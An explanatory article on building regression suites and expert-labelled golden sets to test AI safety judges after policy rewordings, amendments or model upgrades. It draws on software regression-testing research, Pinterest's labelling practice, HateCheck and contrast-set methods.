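# Regression test suites and golden sets for AI safety judges when the policy changes

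## Safety judges, written policies and golden sets

A safety judge is a language model or classifier that decides whether a piece of content breaks a safety policy. The policy is a set of written rules, divided into clauses. It might cover harassment on a social platform or the topics a chatbot for teenagers should avoid. Companies use safety judges because human reviewers cannot read every post or chatbot reply. Policies change often, and after each change the operator needs to know whether the judge applies the new rules correctly and still gives the right answers on content the change didn't affect. One way to find out is to keep a collection of cases with expert answers and rerun the judge on all of them after every change.

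### What goes in and what comes out

A judge that works from a written policy takes in the policy, the content to be judged and an instruction about the form of the answer. The content may be a post, a user's question, a chatbot's reply or a log of an AI agent's actions. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the manual for a judge model that the company released in October 2025, recommends that a policy prompt contain instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violating from permitted content, and four to six short borderline examples.

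The judge's answer can be a single character, 1 for a violation and 0 for none, or a small record that names the broken clause, with or without a short rationale. Naming the clause lets a test check whether the judge applied the right rule, which a bare 1 does not. If a judge flags a spam post under the harassment clause, the verdict is correct for the wrong reason, and a later edit to that clause may reverse it.

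Judges of this sort have three main uses. One is filtering a chatbot's inputs and outputs. OpenAI does this with an internal judge, Safety Reasoner. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then checks it against a detailed taxonomy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches.

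On a social platform, safety judges moderate posts or measure how common violations are. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, report that Pinterest replaced majority votes of three human reviewers with a language model to estimate the prevalence of violating content, and that this cut costs more than thirtyfold.

In a safety evaluation, the judge reads what a tested model wrote or did, and its verdicts are combined into a safety score. OpenAI graded gpt-oss-safeguard's own chat replies this way. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) point out in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that model rankings and deployment decisions depend on such scores. An error in a filter harms a particular user, whereas an unnoticed change to an evaluation judge's prompt can make a new model look safer than the old one when the two behave alike.

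### Trained classifiers and judges that read the policy

The older way to build a judge is to label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under the policy and train a classifier on them. OpenAI's Moderation API works like this. The classifier isn't given the policy itself and learns a boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common. When the policy changes, the labels still follow the old rules, so the operator has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier.

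gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input each time it runs. It comes in two sizes, with 120 and 20 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. To change the rules, a developer changes the text. OpenAI made a similar case in August 2023 for moderation with GPT-4, and claimed that the cycle of writing and refining a policy would shrink from months to hours. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, call this approach "policy-as-prompt". They add that writing the new prompt and trying it out before deployment still take time, however fast the edit itself is.

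Some models fall between the two designs. Neumann and colleagues describe Meta's Llama Guard as taking a safety taxonomy as input, while OpenAI's guide lists it among "prebaked" models with built-in definitions of what is unsafe.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the more flexible gpt-oss-safeguard. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, compared the two approaches on 50,000 expert-labelled posts from before and after a revision of the rules on hostility between men and women. It measured precision, the share of posts a model placed at a given risk level that experts had also placed there. A fine-tuned model averaged 77.2% before the revision and 65.1% after it. A model that only had the policy in its prompt fell from about 50% to about 46%, averaged over the four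 risk levels. The prompted model's precision fell less but was still much lower after the revision. Both models were baselines for a rival system that the paper proposes, and the test covered one narrow domain, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the fine-tuned model's overall advantage, which agrees with OpenAI's statement.

### Labels, verdicts and golden sets

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of ready-made policies written as prompts. One covers dangerous challenges, such as a viral dare to take too much Benadryl, an allergy medicine. It gives "Where can I buy Benadryl?" as an example of permitted content and "Where can I buy Benadryl to try the challenge?" as an example of a violation.

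- A **label** is what experts say the correct verdict is, under one named version of the policy. For the question that mentions the challenge, the label is "violation".
- A **verdict** is what the judge returns. If the judge passes that question, its verdict is "no violation".
- A **false negative** is a violation that the judge lets through, as in that last case.
- A **false positive** is permitted content that the judge flags. A judge that objects to the plain question about where to buy Benadryl commits one.
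- A **golden set** is a curated collection of cases with expert labels, which serves as the reference for correctness. The two Benadryl questions and a few hundred others, each with its label, would make a golden set for this policy.
- A **regression suite** is the golden set together with the procedure that reruns and scores it after every change. For the teen policy, that could be a script that sends every question to the judge whenever someone edits the text, compares verdicts with labels, and lists the cases where the verdict has changed.

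At Pinterest, policy specialists write and finalize the labels. Tian and colleagues accept that this makes each label expensive and keeps the golden set small.

*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports how the two models did on a golden set. OpenAI gave the model several policies at once with each test input, and counted the input as correct only if the model matched the labels under every policy. On this multi-policy accuracy, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 43.6%. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking 43.2%, and gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, 32.5%.

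A judge that scores 46.3% could still be right most of the time on each policy, because an input counts as correct only if the judge gets every policy right. For example, if a judge is right 90% of the time on each policy and its errors are independent, it gets all the policies right on an input with seven of them with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%. OpenAI does not state how many policies each input carried, so outsiders cannot convert 46.3% into a rate per policy.

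The figure shows that even a purpose-built judge makes many mistakes before any edits, so a regression suite has to compare each rerun with the previous run as well as with the labels. A strict total can also hide changes, because an edit that fixes verdicts under one policy and breaks as many under another may leave the total unchanged.

### A label belongs to a version of the policy

Whether a piece of content is a violation depends on the policy used to judge it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) express this as a formula in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. A piece of content has a representation *z*, made up of the safety category it touches (if any) and its severity. A policy *s* is a rule μₛ that maps representations to labels, so the correct label is *y* = μₛ(*z*). In their example, the sentence "women have historically been discriminated against" falls in the category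 of violence and hate, at low severity because it is neutral information. It is safe under their standard policy, but the same *z* is a violation under a policy that treats even neutral mentions of a category as unsafe.

A label is therefore incomplete without a policy version, and scoring against the wrong version can reward the wrong judge. Xiaohongshu's revision changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. Against the old labels, a judge that follows the new rules perfectly would score 80%, while one that follows the old rules perfectly would score 100%. Pinterest guards against this by tying every label to a specific, immutable version of the policy. ASSEBench, a benchmark of agent logs, offers agent-safety researchers a ready-made example. Weng and colleagues explain that each of its 1,476 items has one human label under a strict standard and another under a lenient one.

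### Why a one-line edit needs a test

Retraining a classifier takes time and money, and a team that has just retrained one will normally test it. A text edit can be made without that delay, which makes testing easier to skip. Tian and colleagues note that people can change a language model's decisions "in seconds" through the prompt, whereas human reviewers are slow and costly to retrain. They argue that this speed is useful only alongside a reliable way to measure the effect.

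Changing only the prompt can have a large effect on a judge's results. Tian and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the same cases from Pinterest's golden set for adult content with two prompts, one tuned for few false positives and the other for balance. The balanced prompt raised the false positive rate by 17 percentage points and recall, the share of violations caught, by almost 24. The Pinterest team wanted a difference here, but an accidental edit could have an effect as large.

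Editing one clause can also affect how the judge applies the others. The judge processes the whole prompt for every case, so a line about gambling is part of the input even when the content is a threat. OpenAI found that putting additional policies into one prompt causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy", so adding a clause can lead to wrong verdicts on subjects the clause never mentions. The person who wrote the gambling line will naturally check only a few gambling posts.

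OpenAI suggests running a revised policy through the model before rollout to see how it would label content. This shows which verdicts change but, without expert labels, not which of the changes are correct.

### Three kinds of change that call for a rerun

An **amendment** is a change to the policy that is meant to change some verdicts. Xiaohongshu's revision, for example, used exemption rules, which assign a different risk level to posts that fit an exception. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" looks like a change of style, but it is also an amendment because it weakens the rule. Experts first relabel the golden set. The judge's verdicts should then move towards the new labels on the cases whose labels changed, and its correct verdicts on the remaining cases should stay the same. If the amendment only relaxes the rules, Weng and colleagues expect nearly all the changes to run from unsafe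 to safe, and a substantial number in the opposite direction points to a fault. Some judges, however, keep applying the boundary they learned in training after the policy is amended.

A **rewording** is a change to the policy text or judge prompt that is meant to change no verdict. Examples include replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" and moving an exception from the middle of a clause to the top. A new output format also counts, though it leaves the rules alone. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard reasons more carefully when the prompt asks for a rationale, so adding that request may change verdicts. The labels stay the same after a rewording, and ideally the verdicts do too.

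A few verdicts may change even when nobody touches the prompt, because language models do not always give the same answer twice. A change in the verdict on one case between two runs is a **flip**, and flips on an identical prompt are **jitter**. Weng and colleagues subtract the jitter rate from the flip rate after a rewording to get the **excess flip rate**. If 3% of verdicts flip after a rewording and 1% flip when the old prompt runs again, the excess flip rate is 2 percentage points, and only that part is attributed to the rewording.

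A **new judge model** applying the same policy text also leaves every label unchanged. Changed verdicts are welcome if they go from wrong to right, so the new judge should make fewer errors against the labels, with no cluster of new errors under any clause. The same standard applies when a team edits the prompt to fix known errors without changing the policy.

It is tempting to skip the rerun for a model upgrade on the assumption that newer is better, or at least stricter. Evidence from outside safety is against that:

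- Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three model families score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient. The newer Gemma was stricter on a constructed test set, but not clearly so on the wider pool. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals in that pool an identical score, while still writing a separate, specific rationale for each.
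- Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in two upgrade paths, on general preference and quality judgements. Only two showed a significant gain after correction for multiple tests.
- In essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) covers five version updates, and the shifts in severity differed in sign and size even within one model family.

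None of these studies tested safety judges, so the size of the shifts may not carry over. The Mistral case still supports keeping both violating and permitted content in a golden set, because a judge that has started giving every case the same verdict would pass a set containing only cases where that verdict is correct.

When a judge runs on another company's servers, the model behind a given name can change without the operator doing anything. Pinterest therefore reruns an unchanged model and prompt on a fixed version of its golden set from time to time. Because the cases, labels and prompt are constant, a significant change in the scores points to a bug in the pipeline, a changed dependency, or randomness in how the model runs.

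## How software testers treat old tests when the specification changes

Programmers had to deal with outdated test answers long before anyone gave a policy to a language model. A software test pairs an input with the output required by the specification, the written statement of what the program should do. **Regression testing** means rerunning existing tests on a modified program to check that the change has not broken something that used to work. The simplest method, retest-all, runs every test, which can be slow and expensive. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) cites estimates that regression testing can account for as much as half the cost of maintaining software.

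Suppose an online shop charges £4 for delivery and waives the fee on orders of £50 or more. Its tests include orders of £20 (expected fee £4), £60 (no fee) and £80 (no fee). If a programmer rewrites the fee calculation to make it faster, all three expected answers still hold, and a failure points to a mistake. If the shop raises the threshold to £75, the fee for the £60 order should be £4. A correct program then fails the old test, while one that nobody has updated passes it.

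### Corrective and progressive regression testing

Leung and White (1989) named these two situations in *Insights into regression testing*. In their survey *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, Yoo and Harman (2007) credit them with the first systematic approach to the subject and summarise the distinction. **Corrective regression testing** applies when the code or its design changes but the specification does not, as with the faster fee calculation. Testers can reuse the old tests as they stand. **Progressive regression testing** applies when the specification changes, as with the new threshold, and testers have to check the new program against the new specification.

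Under this division, rewording the policy or switching to a new judge model calls for corrective testing, and amending the policy calls for progressive testing. Nobody can tell which one applies from the size or look of an edit. In ordinary software, the specification and the code are separate documents, and a programmer can change one without the other. A policy prompt serves as both, because experts use it to label cases and the judge takes it as input. So before anyone reads the results of a rerun, a person has to say whether the edit was meant to change the correct verdict on any case.

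Leung and White also sorted tests into five classes, three for existing tests and two for tests that still have to be written.

| Class | Meaning | Example after the shop raises its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable | Runs only through unchanged code, so testers can skip it now and keep it for later versions | A test of the address form |
| Retestable | Runs through changed code, so testers need to run it again | The £20 and £80 orders |
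| Obsolete | No longer a valid test of the new version | The £60 order with "no fee" as its expected answer |
| New-structural | Written to exercise new or modified parts of the code | A test of a message that the programmer adds for orders just short of £75 |
| New-specification | Written to check the modified part of the specification | Orders of £74.99 and £75 |

A test can become obsolete even though its expected answer is still right. Yoo and Harman also count as obsolete tests that no longer test what they were designed to test, and tests that no longer add to the coverage of the program's structure. For example, an order of £49.99 used to check the edge of the free-delivery rule. The fee is still £4 under the new threshold, but the order is now far from the edge. Similarly, when a policy amendment moves the border, a borderline post in a golden set can keep its correct label but become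 an easy case.

Rothermel and Harrold assume that testers have removed the obsolete tests before they choose which of the others to rerun. They call this assumption necessary for reusing tests, because a tester who does not know which expected answers are out of date cannot tell whether a result is correct. The outdated cases in a golden set must also be identified, but a case whose label has changed is worth keeping under its new label, because it can show whether the judge applies the amended policy.

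Yoo and Harman point out that later research on selecting and reusing tests deals largely with corrective testing. Progressive testing very likely requires new tests, and researchers mostly left creating them to the separate field of test data generation. The software literature therefore helps more with policy rewordings than with amendments.

### Choosing which tests to rerun

If running the whole suite takes days, a tester may want to run only the tests that a change could affect. Rothermel and Harrold illustrate their method with a small procedure that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file (expected output 0), a file with an invalid entry (expected output an error) and a file containing 1, 2 and 3 (expected output 2). The tester runs each test once on a version of the program that records every branch taken. The records show that only the test with the invalid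 entry reaches the error statement, so if a programmer later edits that statement, the tester needs to rerun only that test.

The algorithm automates this reasoning by comparing control flow graphs of the old and new versions of the program. A control flow graph has a node for each statement and an arrow for each possible next step. The algorithm goes through both graphs together from the start. Where the text of two matching statements differs, it selects every test whose record includes the arrow leading there.

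A selection is **safe** in Rothermel and Harrold's sense if it contains every old test that could expose a fault in the new version, under certain conditions. To achieve this, the method picks all the "modification-traversing" tests, which are those that run through new or altered code or used to run through code that the programmer has deleted. Yoo and Harman set out the argument as a chain:

T_fr = T_mr ⊆ T_mt ⊆ T

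Here T is the whole suite, T_fr the tests that reveal a fault, T_mr the tests whose output differs between the two versions, and T_mt the modification-traversing tests. The chain holds only under three assumptions:

- The old program gave the correct output on every test.
- Testers can identify the obsolete tests.
- Everything that might influence the output, other than the code, stays the same between the two runs.

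Under the first two assumptions, any difference in output on a valid test must indicate a fault. Under the third, a difference can arise only if the test ran through changed code. Yoo and Harman report that Rothermel and Harrold admit the third assumption is not always practical, for example when a team moves a program to another operating system. Random behaviour in the program is also hard to control. Safety is a property of the selection, so a fault that no existing test exposes will stay hidden even if the tester reruns every test.

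Yoo and Harman distinguish selection from two other ways of coping with a large suite. **Minimisation** drops redundant tests, leaving the smallest possible set that still meets every testing requirement. **Prioritisation** keeps all the tests and runs them in an order that should expose faults early, in case the tester has to stop before the end.

The evidence on minimisation is mixed. In one experiment on ten Unix programs that Yoo and Harman describe, researchers shrank the most thorough suites by 44% on average, and the suites lost only 1.45% of their ability to detect faults. Rothermel and colleagues, using different programs and faults, found that more than half of 1,000 suites lost over 50% of that ability, and some lost all of it. One likely reason is that their faults were all hard to detect, so few tests caught each one. A golden set looks more like the second case. Two harassment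 posts covered by the same clause may seem redundant, but a judge can get one right and the other wrong.

### Comparing two policies mechanically

The closest software parallel to amending a safety policy is changing an access-control policy, which sets who may see or change which data. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a tool that takes two versions of such a policy and lists every request on which they differ. Fisler and colleagues call this **change-impact analysis**. It does not need a test suite or a formal statement of what the policy is supposed to achieve.

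Their example is a university's policy on grades. In the starting version, faculty can view and assign both internal grades and external grades, and students can receive external grades. The university then wants to add teaching assistants, who should handle internal grades only. A careless author gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave compares the two versions and finds these changes:

| Request by a teaching assistant | Old policy | New policy | Did the university want this? |
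|---|---|---|---|
| View internal grades | No rule applies | Permit | Yes |
| Assign internal grades | No rule applies | Permit | Yes |
| View external grades | No rule applies | Permit | No |
| Assign external grades | No rule applies | Permit | No |

The tool's output has eight lines because each request appears twice, once for a teaching assistant with the student role and once for one without it. Four of the eight involve external grades, which the change should not have affected. When the author corrects the rule and reruns the comparison, the output lists only requests involving teaching assistants and internal grades.

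Margrave can do this because it treats a request as a set of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is faculty or whether the action is "assign". It converts each policy into a decision diagram, a compact flowchart that leads from the answers to an outcome. It then combines the two diagrams and labels each end point with the outcome from each policy. Any end point with two different outcomes is a change. Fisler and colleagues also ran the tool on the policy of a working system for managing academic conferences. The policy had 50 yes-or-no variables, which allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. The tool computed the difference between two versions in 2 milliseconds.

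A person still has to decide which of the changes are wanted, and the list can hint at a problem without confirming it. When the university adds a role for relatives of faculty, who may take courses and receive grades, all the new permissions concern receiving grades, as intended, but some belong to people who are also faculty. Fisler and colleagues hope this will make a policy author think of two professors married to each other, one of whom takes a course. Margrave also could not trace a change back to the rule in the policy file that caused it, and they left that to future work.

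### Flaky tests

A **flaky test** can pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the code. The causes include concurrent operations that finish in varying order, network faults, and unreliable outside software.

*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests showed some flakiness. About 84% of the observed changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. The average project had around 1,000 tests and needed all of them to pass before a release, so a team could expect about 15 failures unrelated to its code. Developers got used to false alarms and sometimes dismissed a real failure as flaky. A later Google post reported that larger tests were more likely to be flaky.

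Google's usual remedy was to rerun failing tests. Developers could also mark a test as flaky, so that it counted as failed only after three failures in a row. Micco admits that this delays the discovery of real faults, since a 15-minute test needs 45 minutes to fail, and that it encourages people to neglect their flaky tests. The three-failure rule can also hide intermittent faults. If a code change makes a test fail on half its runs, and the runs are independent, it will fail three times in a row only one time in eight. Google also had a tool that removed very flaky tests from the release check and filed a bug report, at the risk of masking a real defect.

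Google's numbers are ten years old and come from one company. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) covers 1,960 open-source Java projects between September 2023 and August 2024. GitHub Actions is a service that automatically builds and tests software when developers change it. Excluding runs that were only waiting for a maintainer's approval, developers reran 52,610 of about 4.9 million builds, and 67.73% of those were flaky, meaning their outcome changed with no change to the code. That is roughly 0.7% of all builds, though the true share is probably higher because the count misses flaky builds that nobody reran. About 29% of the flaky builds needed more than one rerun before the outcome changed.

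Flaky tests also tend to fail together. Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, grouped 810 flaky tests by when they failed and found that 75% belonged to a cluster with shared causes. The clusters averaged 13.5 tests. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Project Flakiness*, found that flaky tests with effects in more than one project touched 55% of the 649 projects in OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform. So a team that sees a dozen tests fail at once can't rule out flakiness just because a dozen independent accidents would be unlikely.

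### Snapshot tests and bulk approval

In an ordinary test, a person works out the expected output from the specification. In a **snapshot test**, the testing tool saves the program's output from the first run and uses it as the expected output for later runs.

*Snapshot Testing*, a documentation page for the JavaScript testing tool Jest, explains the method using a web page link that points to Facebook. When a developer deliberately changes the address to Instagram, the test fails because the output no longer matches the saved copy. The developer then runs a single command that saves new copies for all the failing tests.

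Some of those tests may be failing for a different reason. If the same edit also broke a menu elsewhere on the page, the command saves the broken menu as the expected output. The test then passes while the bug remains and fails when somebody fixes it. Jest's documentation tells developers to fix any bugs before they run the command, and it advises teams to review saved outputs as carefully as code. Jest also lets developers update only the tests whose names match a pattern, or step through the failures one at a time.

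Reviewing changed outputs is the hard part of snapshot testing. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), which studied 340 code repositories and surveyed 60 practitioners, found that adding snapshots improved the detection of deliberately planted faults by a factor of more than 1.3. It also found that comparing old and new outputs puts a heavy mental load on reviewers, and that intended updates set off false alarms. Both problems make it tempting to approve every change.

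A team with a golden set can make the same mistake by copying the judge's new verdicts over the old labels. Say that after a policy amendment, the judge disagrees with the stored labels on 60 of 500 cases. Experts might need a day to review the 60 cases, while a script can overwrite the labels in a second. If 15 of the new verdicts are wrong, the script stores 15 wrong labels. The suite then shows full agreement on all 60 cases, and a better judge that decides those 15 correctly will later appear to fail them. Saving the judge's previous verdicts is still useful for seeing which ones flipped, but they have to stay separate from the experts' labels.

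### Where the parallel with safety judges fails

Margrave can list every difference between two policies because the requests it analyzes are combinations of a fixed set of attributes. Posts and chatbot replies are free text, so nobody can list them all. Safety policies are also written in ordinary prose, which has no exact translation into a decision diagram. A golden set can therefore only sample the content on which two versions of the policy differ.

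Part of the comparison might still be automated. In Alloula and colleagues' formula, a policy assigns a label to each combination of safety category and severity. If a platform wrote its rules as a table with six categories and four severity levels, a script could compare two versions on all 24 combinations and list the labels that changed. The policy's writers could then see whether they had changed more than they intended. The script would not check how the judge assigns posts to categories and severity levels, where it can make mistakes even if the table is correct.

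Safe selection fails for a different reason. It relies on a record of which lines of code each test ran, and no such record exists for a judge. The judge may name the clause it applied, but the same model generates that explanation and may have reached the verdict in some other way. The judge also processes the whole prompt, including the edited line, for every case. Every case is therefore modification-traversing by Rothermel and Harrold's definition, and the only safe selection is the entire suite.

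Rerunning every case is less of a burden with a golden set than it was with software in the 1990s. The main expense in a golden set is expert labelling, as Pinterest's team found, and a rerun needs no more of it. Prioritisation may still save time, since a team can run the cases under the amended clause first and stop if the judge gets most of them wrong.

The three assumptions behind the chain of sets don't hold for a judge either. A judge makes mistakes before any edit, so a changed verdict may mean that the new prompt fixed an old error. Conditions vary between runs because of jitter and unannounced model changes. Only people who read the cases under the new policy can identify the obsolete ones, and experts sometimes disagree.

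Google's requirement that every test pass before release makes sense for code that normally passes them all. A safety judge normally fails some tests, so the same rule would block nearly every change, including improvements.

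## Choosing and labelling the cases in a golden set

A safety policy rarely settles every case clearly, so people have to choose the cases for a golden set and decide the correct verdict on each. Pinterest has published a detailed account of how it does this. Tian and colleagues wanted each label to match the intent of the written policy, and they wanted the cases to cover the full range of content on the platform, including rare and borderline kinds.

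### Who decides the label

Pinterest ranks its sources of labels in a pyramid. From the top down, the levels are:

1. **Policy experts**, who write the policy and have the final say on what it means.
2. **Subject matter experts**, highly trained specialists who label the golden set.
3. **Leads**, experienced reviewers who oversee the large review workforce.
4. **Scalable agents**, meaning that workforce, language models and trained classifiers.

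Labels get cheaper, more plentiful and less reliable towards the bottom. The subject matter experts also adjudicate the labels, meaning they settle the final answer on each case. Tian and colleagues don't describe the procedure. One sensible arrangement is for two experts to label each case independently and a third to resolve any disagreement. If the second expert sees the first label, they may just go along with it, and nobody learns that the clause was unclear.

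Pinterest's measurements suggest why it uses expert labels instead of cheaper ones. On its golden set for adult content, a majority vote of three ordinary reviewers was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer. GPT-5 with the balanced prompt was 0.9 points more accurate than a single reviewer, and every other combination of model and prompt was less accurate. But these comparisons treat the expert labels as correct, so they don't measure how often the experts are wrong.

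Pinterest freezes the golden set as well as the policy. To add cases, the system publishes a new, permanent version of the set, then automatically recalculates its statistics and retests the judges. If a judge scores 84% in March and 88% in June, and someone corrected 20 labels and added 50 cases in between, nobody can tell without a frozen March version whether the judge improved or the test got easier. Versioning also lets Pinterest keep the old labels beside the new ones when experts relabel the set after a policy update.

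### Agreement and correctness

Tian and colleagues assess labellers in two ways. Correctness is how well their answers match the golden set. Reliability is how consistently they agree with one another, and Pinterest measures it with **Cohen's kappa**:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

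The correction matters most when violations are rare. In this invented example, two reviewers label 100 posts taken straight from live traffic and another 100 from a balanced set. In each set they disagree on 10 posts, and each reviewer marks five of those as violations.

| | Live traffic | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "violation" | 5 | 45 |
| Both say "no violation" | 85 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
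| Observed agreement, pₒ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement, pₑ | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

If two reviewers each label 10 in 100 live posts as violations, they would agree by chance on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the posts, so 90% agreement is not very impressive. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which depends on how common violations are, so a team should not compare a kappa from a balanced golden set with one from ordinary traffic.

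Low kappa suggests that the policy is ambiguous or that training has failed, and at Pinterest it triggers a review. High kappa with low correctness suggests that the labellers share a mistake. If a nudity policy exempts classical art and every reviewer has missed the exemption, they will all wrongly flag the same paintings and agree almost perfectly. Tian and colleagues would respond by retraining everyone on that part of the policy. Rewriting the clause might not help, because people already read it the same way. Similarly, a judge that returns the same verdict on every rerun may be consistently wrong.

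Agreement among the experts also limits how finely a golden set can rank judges. *CG-Probes* (2026), which tested safety classifiers on patients' questions, used agreement between oncologists as a ceiling. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily. On three scales, the oncologists agreed with one another at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.82, while gpt-5.4 agreed with the clinicians' reference labels at 0.73, 0.98 and 0.84. On the second and third scales, the model matched the labels about as well as the doctors matched one another, so a judge that scored slightly higher there might only be copying the habits of the particular doctors who wrote the labels.

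### Finding the kinds of content the set lacks

Pinterest draws candidates for its golden set from user reports and from the samples it uses to estimate how common violations are. Both sources can leave gaps, because users report what they notice and dislike, and a sample of traffic contains mostly ordinary posts. Tian and colleagues look for these gaps by automatically grouping content. A model called PinCLIP turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. A second model compresses the embedding into a short series of codes. The first code takes one of 256 values, each standing for a broad cluster of visually similar content.

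**Semantic coverage** is the share of these clusters that appear at least once in the set:

coverage = (number of clusters with at least one case) / 256

A set that touches 192 clusters has a coverage of 75%. The measure counts a cluster as covered whether it holds one case or a hundred, so Pinterest also measures how the mix of clusters differs from live traffic. For this it uses the **Jensen-Shannon divergence**. Let P be the shares of the clusters in the golden set, Q their shares in live traffic, and M the average of the two, cluster by cluster. Then

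JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all the clusters and a cluster with a share of zero adds nothing. The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no cluster in common.

A toy version with four clusters and a golden set of 100 images shows how the two measures behave:

| Cluster | Live traffic (Q) | Golden set (P) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
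| Beach photos | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Fitness | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Paintings | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Cartoons | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |

Three of the four clusters appear in the set, so coverage is 75%. The sum for the golden set is 0.2 log₂(0.5) + 0.2 log₂(1) + 0.6 log₂(1.71), or about 0.267. The sum for live traffic is about 0.270, and averaging the two gives a divergence of 0.27. If experts label 10 cartoons and add them, coverage rises to 100%, but the divergence falls only to 0.21 because the set still has a far larger share of paintings than the traffic does. The team may want this, since a nudity policy is hard to apply to paintings. Tian and colleagues oversample rare and difficult content on purpose and use the divergence to track how far their set departs from live traffic.

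To choose the next batch for labelling, Pinterest trains a classifier to predict from an image's embedding how likely the image is to be in the golden set already. Images that resemble many existing cases get higher scores. The system then samples images in inverse proportion to their scores, so a cartoon that scores 0.05 is ten times as likely to be chosen for expert labelling as a painting that scores 0.5. Once labelled, the cartoon joins the set and affects the next round of scores.

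Tian and colleagues don't report the size, coverage or divergence of their golden set, and they don't compare their sampling method with random selection. The method is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much expert time it saves. It also measures variety in how images look rather than in which rules apply to them, so a set could include all 256 clusters and still have no case that tests the exemption for classical art.

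### Pairs on either side of a rule

An edit to a clause changes the correct verdict only on content near the edge of that clause. Most posts are far from that edge, so a golden set of typical posts can give the same score before and after a serious mistake. Testing a rule requires pairs of cases, one just inside the rule and one just outside it, that are otherwise alike. The two Benadryl questions are such a pair, because they differ only in whether they mention the challenge.

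Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) gave this idea a general form in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Language datasets often have accidental patterns that let a model get the right answer for the wrong reason. To address this, they had experts take a real test item, called the pivot, and make small changes that alter the correct answer. For a pivot x, a contrast set C(x) is a sample of inputs x′ within a small distance ε of x, each with its correct label y′. Nobody has a good formula for distance between texts, so in practice the experts judge what counts as a small change. They did this for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests. About a person-week could produce around 1,000 items, though the effort varied a lot between datasets.

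They also proposed a stricter score, **contrast consistency**, which gives credit only if the model is right on every item in the set. In a collection of Benadryl pairs, a judge that flags every mention of Benadryl gets half of the cases right but has a contrast consistency of zero.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of test cases for hate speech detectors. To decide what to test, the team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations, most of which monitor online hate. They identified 59 candidate abilities and kept 29, each with its own group of test cases. Eighteen groups contain different forms of hate, such as threats and slurs. The other eleven contain harmless sentences, each written by making a minimal change to a hateful one, such as changing "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants".

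Two commercial detectors had opposite weaknesses in these tests. Google Jigsaw's Perspective flagged 96.4% of hateful statements of the form "[group] lives do not matter" but correctly classified only 3.8% of harmless sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die". SiftNinja correctly classified 100% of neutral statements about protected groups but only 7.9% of the most explicit expressions of hatred.

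Five annotators checked every *HateCheck* case, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.93. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. Röttger and colleagues removed those cases and all others built from the same templates, 173 in total, which left 3,728. They had already left out humour because the people they interviewed did not agree on when a joke is hateful. Unlike a research benchmark, a platform can't skip jokes, so its team should keep the disputed cases, mark them as undecided and leave them out of the score.

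Work in 2025 and 2026 has carried the method over to images, medical questions and AI agents:

- Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, used an image-editing model to remove the one feature that made an image unsafe under a written policy. The result was 1,510 pairs. None of the general-purpose vision models they tested got more than 76% of the images right, although the prompt included the policy.
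- Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, made about 60 such pairs, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled every image under five different policies.
- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, built 300 pairs for AI agents. The task and the proposed action stay the same within a pair, and one fact changes, such as whether a rule permits an upload.

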